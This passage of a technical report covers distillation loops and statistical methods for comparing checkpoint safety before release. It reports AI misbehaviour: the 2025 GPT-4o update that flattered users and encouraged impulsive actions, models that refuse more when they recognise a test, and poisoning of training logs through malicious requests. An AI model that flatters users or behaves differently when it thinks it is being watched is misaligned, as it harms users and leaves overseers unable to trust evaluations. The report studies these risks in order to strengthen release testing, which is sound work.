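on text it writes itself, where $\pi_{E_i}$ is an expert and $w_i$ its weight. This stage entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's previous model. According to the report, it also largely avoids the losses that often come with merging weights. T-Tech's merged model, for comparison, lost most of its expert's gain in instruction-following.

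DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of scoring only the token the student generated. In the refusal example, scoring one sampled outcome gives either +0.41 or −1.39, and only the average over many samples approaches −0.311. The full calculation gives the divergence, 0.311, every time, and DeepSeek found that this steadier signal made training more stable. Saving about 128,000 scores per token would take too much memory, so the software stores the teacher's final internal values (7,168 numbers in the larger model's architecture) and reconstructs the scores when needed. The student also generates its training text with the same 4-bit weights that DeepSeek later serves.

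Some systems called on-policy distillation work differently. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that verl, a popular training library, offers both forward KL on the teacher's most likely tokens and reverse KL on sampled tokens.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) summarises similar work elsewhere. The multi-teacher method's usual name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, comes from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. The Chinese company Zhipu trained GLM-5 in several successive reinforcement-learning phases, which eroded some earlier abilities. A final round of distillation restored them, with an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the teacher. NVIDIA distilled more than ten specialist models into Nemotron 3 Ultra. The method also works for small models. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 654-million-parameter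 model for robots and cars at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng.

The method is popular partly because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who used 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation to bring an 8-billion-parameter model to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%.

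These developers could use the same method to protect refusals by including a safety specialist among the teachers, but DeepSeek's account of its distillation stage mentions no such specialist. This matters because a coding expert whose refusals had weakened might pass some of that weakness to the student. Teachers in these systems usually share a base model with the student, and König and colleagues found hidden transfer between models related in that way. However, their students imitated text written by the teacher, and nobody seems to have tested for the effect in on-policy distillation.

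### The loop after release

A deployment loop repeats roughly the same steps for each update:

1. The serving system logs requests and often the model's replies.
2. A filter removes private data such as names and account numbers.
3. A sampling program chooses which requests to use, so that a few very common ones don't dominate.
4. The teacher answers the chosen requests or scores the student's answers.
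5. Engineers train the student, often with LoRA.
6. They test the new checkpoint.
7. If it passes, it replaces the old one, which they keep in case they need to go back.

NVIDIA's *Build Efficient Financial Data Workflows with AI Model Distillation* gives an example of continuous distillation with working code. A large teacher, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, sorts financial news headlines into 13 categories. The software stores the headlines and labels in the same format as ordinary logged requests, fine-tunes smaller Llama models with LoRA, and scores them. Developers can then replace the teacher with the best one, and can run the loop on a schedule or whenever they choose.

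| Student's parameters | F1 with 5,000 examples | With 10,000 | With 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3 billion | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 8 billion | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

These scores count the teacher's labels as correct, so they don't penalize a student for copying the teacher's mistakes. The walkthrough has no step for removing private data and no test of refusals. Neither omission is serious when the data is public headlines and the model only outputs categories, but a company that reused the code for a customer assistant would have to add both.

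NVIDIA's loop works in batches. The best-documented example of a system that learns continuously is a recommender, which predicts what a person will click on, watch or buy. *Rec-Distill* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance trains such models for TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The teacher has up to 24 billion parameters in its main network and keeps learning as new user activity arrives. At each training step, the teacher makes predictions, and the system saves them before the teacher learns from the outcomes. The much smaller student receives those predictions and the outcomes a few minutes later.

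Ding and colleagues can't freeze the teacher, because its predictions quickly go out of date. They measure how much of the teacher's advantage reaches the student by dividing the student's gain from distillation by the teacher's lead over an undistilled student. For shopping advertisements, the student gained 0.44% in AUC and the teacher led by 0.69%, so 64% of the advantage reached the student. In two other applications the figures were 45% and 50%.

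ByteDance also protects its service against a faulty teacher by giving the student two output sections, which the paper calls towers. One tower learns from both the teacher and real outcomes. The other learns from real outcomes alone, and only this one makes predictions for users. Ding and colleagues claim that a delayed or unstable teacher therefore leaves the live service unaffected. That seems too strong, because the teacher's signal also changes the layers beneath, which both towers share.

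The design would be hard to apply to refusals. A recommender system soon receives data on whether someone bought the product, but no comparable signal shows whether a chat model was right to decline a request.

| System | Teacher runs during training | Student learns from its own text | Updates after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's example | No | No | Yes |
| Rec-Distill | Yes, a few minutes ahead | No, it writes no text | Yes |
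| OLIVE | Yes | Partly, from its own openings | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these systems combines all three kinds of online training, so a company that did so for a chat model would be relying on research that has tested the parts separately.

### How refusals could drift

No study appears to have tracked how a deployed language model's refusals change over many production updates. Researchers have measured single rounds of distillation and short sequences of training tasks. Any claim about what happens over dozens of updates, including how far small losses add up, is therefore an inference from those results.

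The best-supported concern is that ordinary traffic contains few harmful requests. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of safety in single rounds and, in the benchmark that Hou and colleagues cite, over a sequence of tasks. The share of harmful requests in a company's traffic is harder to find out. If it were one in 10,000, to use an invented figure, an update on 25,000 requests would contain two or three harmful ones on average, far too few to cover SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, and about 8% of such updates would contain none. Filters that block or delete sensitive requests before training would reduce the number further.

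On-policy distillation doesn't solve this, because the teacher can grade only replies to the prompts in the sample. One precaution is to add a fixed set of harmful prompts to every update. The set may not need to be huge, since in one test Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 5,120 replies to a single mathematics prompt and roughly matched the teacher's score on a whole competition. But refusals may generalise less well, because fine-tuning affects some categories of harm more than others.

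The erosion may also be partly reversible. Hou and colleagues describe research that found some apparent forgetting was a recoverable loss of task alignment and the underlying knowledge was intact. This fits Guo and colleagues' view that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing.

Changes to the teacher can also cause drift. A company may switch to a stronger teacher, or the provider of a commercial model may change it without much notice. König and colleagues measured hidden transfer from deliberately weakened teachers, so it is an inference that a routine upgrade could have a similar effect. They also point out that evaluations of distillation check whether the student has kept the teacher's abilities, but not whether it has picked up other traits. A loop that scores students by their agreement with the teacher, as NVIDIA's does, can't detect that the teacher has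 gotten worse.

Rec-Distill shows that a frozen teacher would stop supplying current knowledge, so freezing the teacher isn't a complete answer. The two-teacher arrangement suggested for compression could also be used here, with the reference checkpoint as the teacher for harmful requests. GLM-5 and the Thinking Machines Lab experiment suggest that an earlier checkpoint can restore lost skills, but neither result concerns refusals. Budathoki and colleagues leave open whether a student can improve at its task and keep refusing harmful requests without explicit safety training.

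User feedback can reward flattery. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are flattering, that users approve 60% of those and 45% of candid answers, and that the company trains only on approved answers. If the next model reproduces that mixture, its share of flattering answers is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.60}{0.20 \times 0.60 + 0.80 \times 0.45} = 0.25.$$

After five rounds it exceeds half. The same selection would remove refusals if users seldom approve of them. These numbers are invented and the effect on a distillation loop is inferred, but OpenAI did withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. A loop avoids this particular problem if the teacher writes every answer and nobody uses ratings to choose among them.

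Anyone who can send requests can also influence training by adding to the logs. Tan and colleagues measured how much damage a small share of malicious examples can do, but in their data both the requests and the answers were harmful. In a distillation loop, an attacker normally controls only the requests, so they have to find prompts that the teacher answers badly. That this could work against a real deployment loop is an inference. The risk is greater if the company also trains on ratings or on the student's old replies, since an attacker can influence those more directly.

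The sampling method can reduce the number of requests such an attack needs. If a company chose training data by the square-root rule that T-Tech used for its benchmark, 100 malicious requests with 100 different templates would get as many places in the training data as 10,000 ordinary requests that share one template. Capping the number of examples per account would limit this, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

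## How is a checkpoint's safety compared with the one before it?

A team compares two checkpoints by sending both the same prompts and counting the prompts on which they behave differently. It should do this after every stage that changes the weights, because a later stage can hide or undo the effects of an earlier one. Comparing only the overall percentages and approving a checkpoint because no test found a significant decline are common shortcuts, and either can miss a real loss of safety.

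### What to test

The refusal rate covers only part of a model's safety behaviour. A fuller set of tests looks like this:

| What to measure | What the test sends | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Plain requests for dangerous help | Giving the help |
| Jailbreaks | Similar requests in disguise, for example inside a role-play | Giving the help |
| Wrong refusals | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusing |
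| Bias | Questions about social groups that the text leaves open | Guessing from a stereotype |
| Truthfulness | Questions with a popular but false answer | Repeating the false answer |
| Company rules | For a bank, requests for advice it may not give | Breaking the rule |
| Tool use | Tasks with a forbidden shortcut | Taking the shortcut |

Public benchmarks cover most of these, but a company has to write its own tests for its own rules. Kadadekar used public tests of refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias, and lists what they leave out: privacy leaks, attacks spread over several turns, attempts to extract the system prompt, and all languages except English. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits 21 open-weight models in English only, and acknowledges that safety training often works differently in other languages. A bank with Spanish-speaking customers therefore needs to test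 its model with Spanish prompts.

Testing a checkpoint for wrong refusals requires at least two kinds of harmless prompt. The 4-bit Llama that Kaya tested became more cautious with harmless requests written like jailbreaks, but not with ordinary ones.

The tests should run on the exact build that users will reach, with the same chat template, system prompt and serving software. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Amazon in which Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.2% on a group of standard benchmarks at 16 bits, while a 4-bit version scored 17.7% in vLLM, a serving program. A spot check of the 4-bit version in different software found a much smaller loss, which suggested a bug in vLLM. A team that tested only in the other software could have approved a build that performed very badly in service. The benchmarks measured accuracy, but a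 fault of this kind could also affect refusals.

### Pairing the answers

Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful prompts to an old checkpoint and a new one. The old one refuses 950 and the new one 930.

| | New refuses | New complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old refuses | 915 | 35 |
| Old complies | 15 | 35 |

The refusal rate has fallen by 2 points, but a different 1,000 prompts would have given a slightly different result. The 950 prompts on which the checkpoints agree reveal nothing about which one refuses more. The evidence lies in the $b = 35$ prompts that changed to compliance and the $c = 15$ that changed to refusal. With $N$ prompts in all, the loss is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

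$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{50 - 0.4}}{1000} = 0.0070.$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It excludes zero, so the new checkpoint very probably refuses less.

An engineer who treated the two results as independent samples would get a larger standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{1000}} = 0.0106.$$

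That gives an interval from −0.1 to 4.1 points. Because the interval includes zero, the engineer would conclude that the test had found no significant change. This calculation ignores that both checkpoints answered the same prompts. An unusually difficult set of prompts lowers both refusal rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes most of that effect.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the same idea. If an update has no overall effect, each changed prompt is as likely to have moved towards refusal as towards compliance, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 35 or more heads in 50 tosses is 0.33%. Doubling that to allow for equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 0.66%, which is strong evidence that the refusal rate has changed.

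A paired test also needs fewer questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, and finds that the paired test typically needs less than half as many. Kübler and colleagues used pairing to detect a 0.79-point drop in the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 25,000 questions.

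They also suggest removing questions whose score is unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 questions got the same score every time. Removing such questions is riskier in safety tests, because the prompts that a model always refuses probably include the most dangerous ones, and a team needs to know if the model stops refusing any of them.

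### Showing that a loss is small enough

McNemar's test can show that refusals have changed, but a team deciding on a release needs to know whether any loss is small enough to accept. A non-significant result doesn't show that the loss is acceptable, because a test with very few prompts will rarely show a significant loss.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new checkpoint is not much worse than the old one. The team first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and the checkpoint passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below that margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would do more harm. In the example above, the upper limit is 3.4 points, so the new checkpoint fails with a 2-point margin. If 25 prompts had changed in each direction, the upper limit would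 have been 1.4 points and the checkpoint would have passed.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated the two approaches on a hypothetical update, with 512 test examples in each of 32 categories. The update improved 31 categories but lost 2.2 points in the other, slightly more than the 2 points allowed. A rule that blocked only statistically significant harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, whereas a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

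The permissive rule became more likely to miss real harm as the number of categories grew. Testing more categories produces more false alarms, so the rule required stronger evidence of harm in each one. The non-inferiority test doesn't need this correction if an update must pass in every category, because an update that is unacceptable in one category can pass overall only if the test for that category wrongly passes it.

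The drawback is that the procedure also rejects good updates. When the same three researchers tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every update because there were only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit. Nearly all their other evidence comes from simulations, so it is unclear how often the procedure would approve a useful language-model update.

The number of prompts a team needs depends on how many answers change between checkpoints. If 5% change and the true loss is zero, the team needs about 1,300 prompts for a 90% chance of meeting a 2-point margin. If the true loss is 1 point, it needs about 5,200. With only 100 prompts in a category, the interval extends about 4.4 points either side of the estimate, so a 2-point margin for each category would require many more prompts.

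Tests of tool use are often smaller still, because each scenario takes longer to build and run. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models on the same scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.6-27B misbehaved at exactly the same rate. But the interval for the difference ran from −16.2 to +16.2 percentage points, so either model could be considerably worse.

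Translations and rewordings of a request add less information than new requests would. A hundred harmful requests in ten languages make 1,000 prompts, but a checkpoint that starts answering a request in Spanish may well start answering it in Portuguese too. If all ten versions of each request always changed together, the team would effectively have 100 prompts, and the interval in the worked example would extend 4.4 points each way instead of 1.4. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) accounts for this by resampling the original requests and keeping all versions of each one together.

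A checkpoint that produces no failures on 300 harmful prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate has a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300. At 100,000 harmful requests a month, that rate would mean about 1,000 harmful answers.

### How much changes when nothing important has

In the worked example, 50 answers changed. To find out whether that is unusual, a team can test a control build, a version of the old checkpoint with a change that shouldn't matter. The team might run the same weights on different hardware or convert them to 8 bits.

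Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its scores changed. Up to 2.8% changed when they switched the hardware or the serving software, but any difference in average accuracy was within chance. Tiny numerical differences caused these changes, and differences of the same kind changed individual replies in Abbas and colleagues' tests. Some safety labels also changed in the 8-bit copies that Kaya used as control builds, but the overall rates did not shift.

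Deployed models often pick each word at random according to its probability, which adds much more variation. When Kaya sampled from two models this way, repeated runs of the same unquantized weights received different labels on 15% of prompts for one model and 19% for the other. Those replies already began with a few words of compliance, which probably makes the outcome less stable than usual. If a deployed model samples its words, its team should run each prompt several times and compare average refusal rates, counting each prompt only once in the statistics.

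The number of changed answers is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. In Kübler and colleagues' study, two 8-bit versions of the same Llama model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of scores, but only the second lost accuracy, by 0.79 points. The team should check whether the changes lean in one direction. If a control build changed 26 answers towards compliance and 24 towards refusal, the 35 and 15 in the example would look like a real effect of the update. If the control changed 33 and 17, the team should suspect a fault in the test, such as a difference in the prompt format.

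### When the judge makes the mistake

The labels usually come from a judge model, whose mistakes can distort the comparison. Suppose that $\theta$ is the true share of harmful replies, $q_1$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $q_0$ the share of safe replies that it correctly passes. The share it labels harmful is then

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

A new checkpoint can appear safer than the old one even when it is less safe, if the judge misses more of its harmful replies. Suppose the old checkpoint complies with 5% of harmful prompts and the new one with 7%. The judge never mislabels a safe reply, and it catches 90% of the old checkpoint's harmful replies. It catches only 60% of the new checkpoint's, because the new checkpoint adds warnings to them. The measured attack success rates are then 4.5% for the old checkpoint and 4.2% for the new one.

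False alarms matter too, particularly when harmful replies are rare. If the judge also mislabelled 2% of safe replies as harmful, the old checkpoint's reported rate would rise from 4.5% to 6.4%.

A team can correct for these errors if it knows how often the judge makes them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample with human labels and rearranging the formula:

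$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For the new checkpoint, this gives $0.042/0.6 = 0.07$, the true rate. If the team instead reuses the 90% it measured on the old checkpoint, it gets $0.042/0.9 = 0.047$, and the new checkpoint still looks safer than the old one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a judge's quality can depend on which model it is grading. He measured quality as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen2.5 7B. In one subject, using a single correction for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. These were knowledge questions, and two versions of the same model may differ less than models from two companies. Even so, a team should hand-label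 some replies from both checkpoints, as T-Tech's engineers did when they checked their quality judge against experts.

Kaya chose those replies efficiently, labeling every pair on which the judge's verdict changed and a random sample of the pairs on which it didn't. The random sample is necessary because a judge can make the same mistake about both replies in a pair. A second judge model, ideally from a different developer, is a cheaper check, but both judges can still miss the same problems.

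### A fixed reference

Even a perfect comparison with the previous checkpoint can miss a slow decline. Suppose a company updates its model every two weeks and lets the refusal rate for harmful requests fall by up to 1 percentage point each time. A model that starts the year refusing 95% of these requests could pass the check at all 26 updates and end the year refusing 69%.

In the worst case, every update loses the full 1-point margin. A strict non-inferiority test would seldom pass such an update, but with enough prompts it would pass updates that had each lost half a point, and 26 of those would add up to a loss of 13 points. Comparing every update with a fixed reference checkpoint, as well as with the previous one, solves this problem. With a total margin of 2 points against the reference, a model that lost 1 point per update would almost certainly fail by the third update.

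Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies it in diagnostic software, which has to detect illness without raising false alarms. A language model similarly has to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

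In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update looked like a reasonable trade-off, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. A policy of comparing each update only with the latest approved version let both measures decline substantially. Policies of comparing it with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

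Comparing an update only with the original version has the opposite weakness, because the update can lose all the later gains and still match the original. In another simulation, the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. Because of this weakness, checking against the original alone worked about as badly as approving every update. Checking against the latest version gave the best average performance in that simulation.

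A company should therefore compare each update with both the reference and the best version it has approved since. Feng and colleagues' method runs the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure, so the individual tests don't need stricter thresholds. The company will sometimes need a new reference, for example after deliberately changing its rules on what to refuse. It should run a full set of tests before choosing one, because any later decline will be measured from the new reference.

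### Finding the stage that caused the loss

Comparing a model with the reference shows how much safety behaviour the pipeline has lost in total. A team has to test the checkpoint from each stage to find out where the loss happened. The clearest demonstration comes from a small self-driving system.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, trained a network to steer a simulated car and then compressed it in several ways. They tested each version on five courses, using the same eight starting conditions. Three courses required the car to follow a lane, one of them with pedestrians crossing. The other two also required it to stop at a line and then drive on. To pass a course, a version had to meet fixed safety requirements and not do much worse than the original network.

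| Version | Three courses without a stop | Two courses with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | Fails all | Fails both |
| Pruned, then distilled on one stop course | Fails all | Completes both |
| Pruned, then distilled on all five courses | Passes all | Passes both |
| The same, then converted to 8 bits | Passes all | Fails both: stops and stays there |
| The same, with quantization-aware training at 8 bits | Passes all | Fails both: drives through the line |
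| Original converted to 8 bits without pruning | Passes all | Passes both |

Pruning removed the network's ability to drive on after stopping. The tests after each stage show that distillation restored this ability and that the conversion to 8 bits undid part of distillation's effect. An engineer who tested only the final 8-bit version would see it fail to drive on, and might well conclude that distillation had failed and collect more distillation data. A different number format was the better remedy, because a 16-bit version of the distilled network passed all five courses.

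The last row of the table complicates this further, because the same 8-bit conversion did not harm the unpruned network. A team can't assume that results from testing each compression method once on the original model will hold when the methods are combined.

The study also shows the danger of measuring similarity to the original instead of behaviour. The version that drove through the stop line matched the original's steering and speed commands more closely than did the version that waited there forever.

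The network had only 6,210 parameters after pruning, so these failures may not occur in language models. With eight runs per course, even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 31%. But the reasoning about stages doesn't depend on the network's size. If a pipeline weakened refusals in fine-tuning, restored them in a repair step and lost some again in quantization, its final score alone wouldn't show those changes.

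### What a fixed test set misses

Comparing checkpoints over time requires the same prompts, but a fixed set gradually becomes less informative as attackers invent new jailbreaks, users make new kinds of request, and public test prompts end up in training data. A team can keep one set fixed for comparisons and add a fresh set for each release. It should also run the new prompts on the reference checkpoint so that the comparison remains paired.

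Repeated use also weakens a test set. Engineers who merge weights, as T-Tech's did, may try many mixtures and keep the one with the best scores. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate updates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. When any candidate that passed could be released, a harmful one was released in 97.5% of trials, although each test had at most a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing the candidate on one set of prompts and testing it once on another. If it fails and they repair it, they need new prompts for the next test. The old checkpoint stays in service until a candidate passes.

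A harder problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies in which models that wrote in their reasoning that a prompt looked like a test refused more often. Stronger evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour comes from other experiments, in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its compliance with harmful requests changed.

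The effect varies considerably among open-weight models like those in most company pipelines. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of the 37 such models tested could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, though only moderately well. When the researchers framed requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 points. That drop is ambiguous, because a model may treat a hypothetical request as less dangerous. The study also found no single measure of test recognition that reliably predicted how safely a model behaves in use.

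A paired comparison cancels the effect of test recognition only if both checkpoints recognise tests equally often. Suppose that a model refuses 97% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 85% otherwise, and that an update raises the share of test prompts it recognises from 30% to 60%. The gate would record a 3.6-point improvement in the refusal rate, from 88.6% to 92.2%, but the model would still refuse 85% of harmful requests from users, because those requests don't look like tests.

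Teams can reduce the problem by writing test prompts that resemble real requests, including their spelling mistakes, system prompts and surrounding documents. If they have enough harmful requests from real traffic, they can also compare refusal rates on those requests with refusal rates on the benchmark. A gap between the two may also reflect differences in subject or difficulty, but a gap that widens after an update is a good reason to investigate.

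## What do companies check before release, and what do rules require?

A test affects a release only if someone has decided beforehand which results will block it. Companies rarely publish those decisions. In May 2025, OpenAI published one of the fullest accounts of a release decision, explaining how it had approved an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and why it withdrew the update within days. Much of the other material on release procedures is advice from lawyers, vendors and regulators, which doesn't show what companies do.

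### What could stop a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, changing the model's personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update involved new post-training. Engineers often tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model, and then ran a series of checks on it.

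| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | An estimate of how useful the model would be |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | A matter of judgment |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Could block the launch |
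| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |
| Small user trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Evidence for the final decision |

For models that might be among the most capable available, OpenAI also tested for severe risks such as help with biological weapons and had people inside and outside the company try to make the models misbehave.

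The user trial was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

### The update that passed and failed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first statement.

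The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements of each change's separate effect.

OpenAI's update did well in offline tests, and trial users liked it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Staff had discussed that risk before, but nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers still reported that the model felt slightly wrong. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because trial users had responded well.

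The trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it measured users' approval, which training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. A trial can catch this error only if it also measures something that training didn't reward, such as whether the model corrects a user who is wrong.

OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measure or a tester's judgment and the user trial looks good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. This is a stated policy, and the review doesn't report that it has blocked any later update. The review also doesn't identify who can refuse a release, which matters a lot when testers' impressions can block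 a launch, because someone has to decide how many uneasy testers are enough.

### Live trials and rollback

Before a new checkpoint answers any users, a team can run it in shadow. The serving system sends a copy of each request to the new checkpoint, but users receive only the old one's answers. This gives the team two answers to the same request, so it can use the paired comparison described earlier. An A/B test doesn't allow that comparison because each request goes to only one version.

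Shadow running has limits in long conversations because the user's next message responds to the old checkpoint's answer rather than the new one's. If the model can call other programs, the team also has to stop the shadow copy from making real bookings or payments.

The next step is usually to give the new checkpoint a small share of traffic and increase it in stages. This works well for detecting slowdowns, crashes and common mistakes, but much less well for detecting changes in refusals. Suppose a company with T-Tech's 116 million monthly requests sends 1% of them to a new checkpoint, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The new checkpoint would receive about 116 harmful requests in a month. If its refusal rate had fallen from 95% to 90%, it would give about 12 harmful answers, compared with 6 from the old checkpoint on the same number of requests. A difference that small could easily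 be due to chance, and the team would have to find those answers among more than a million. User ratings wouldn't help much, because people who want dangerous instructions are likely to rate answers that provide them highly.

Small applications may not have enough traffic for a trial. Tsymboi and colleagues report that many applications at T-Tech appear and disappear before any of them has enough traffic for a reliable A/B test, so the company depends on offline benchmarks built from production requests. Dashore and colleagues report that Capital One also used offline scenarios to check its final build.

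The team needs the previous build ready to serve in case a release goes wrong. That build includes the old weights, system prompt, chat template and quantized file. It also includes any draft model trained for that version, without which the system will run more slowly. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem with a new system prompt, which it could deploy faster than a full rollback.

Rolling back a model also doesn't undo its past actions. A bank's agent might move money or change customer records before anyone notices a fault. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a law firm's summary of new US guidance for bank examiners, lists procedures for reversing harmful actions as well as for suspending the system.

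### A record for every checkpoint

A team has to know exactly what each version contains to compare versions or restore one. The items below are recommendations based on the failures described in earlier sections, not a standard that companies are known to follow.

| Item to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Lets the team trace a loss to the stage that caused it |
| Training data and filters | Shows whether the model saw harmful examples or any refusals |
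| Teacher's exact version and instructions | A provider may change a commercial model behind the same name |
| Quantization program, settings and calibration texts | Two builds labelled "4-bit GPTQ" can behave differently |
| Chat template, system prompt and serving software | Each can change the answers without changing the weights |
| Every test answer, not only the totals | Paired comparison needs the old answers |
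| Approver and any exceptions | Shows who accepted a known weakness |

The checkpoint itself belongs in the archive as well. *Ontology-Amplified Distillation and Contextuality Auditing for Sovereign Enterprise Language Models* (Tuan, 2026) records digital fingerprints of its 451 teacher responses, preference data, test set and final results. A fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, so an outsider can confirm that the published inputs are the ones Tuan used. But someone cleaned up the computer before archiving the trained checkpoints and the exact files used for supervised fine-tuning, and nobody can recreate those files exactly because the source material has since changed. Other researchers can still check the arithmetic, but they can't run a new safety test on the model.

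### Eight gates, one of them run

Tuan's study is also a rare published example of release gates for a distilled model in a regulated industry, in this case Vietnamese finance. Data rules there can prevent a bank from sending customer records to a foreign AI service. The student model was Qwen3.6-27B, trained first on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and then with DPO on 47 synthetic preference pairs. The intended product is a 4-bit model of about 14 GB that runs on the institution's own hardware.

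The study relies on an ontology, a structured description of a field that covers its roles, concepts, regulations and ways of working. For each task, a program puts a relevant extract of up to 800 tokens into the prompt. If the extract is too long, the program always keeps the regulations and roles and cuts other material.

The plan defines eight gates, two of which are binding. One tests whether the model declines questions outside its field instead of giving confident wrong answers. The other tests whether its answers follow the ontology at least as well as GPT-5's do. Tuan ran only the GPT-5 comparison and postponed the other seven gates, including tests of answer quality, cost, dialects and consistency over several turns.

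Both models passed 36 of the 40 test tasks, so the student passed the gate, but the standard was very low. An answer counted as grounded if it contained at least one of the task's ontology terms, which the prompt had already supplied. An answer that misused a term, or gave illegal advice while using one, scored the same as an answer that used it correctly. Tuan had planned to score four things, including compliance with regulations, but this measure captured only part of one and did not test whether the model's answers complied.

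The sample is also too small for the comparison. The two models differed on only four tasks, two in each direction, and the 95% interval for the difference extends four tasks either way, or 10 percentage points. The gate requires the student's score to be at least equal to GPT-5's, with no allowance for chance. Suppose the student were truly worse, so that it won only a quarter of the tasks on which the two models differ. With four such tasks, it would still win at least two, and pass, 26% of the time:

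$$1 - 0.75^4 - 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3 = 0.26.$$

A student exactly as good as GPT-5 would fail 31% of the time. A non-inferiority test would handle both errors better but would need far more than 40 tasks.

Tuan argues that the result doesn't depend on the precision of the deployed checkpoint, because rounding has little effect on a count of terms. If so, the gate would also miss most damage from quantization.

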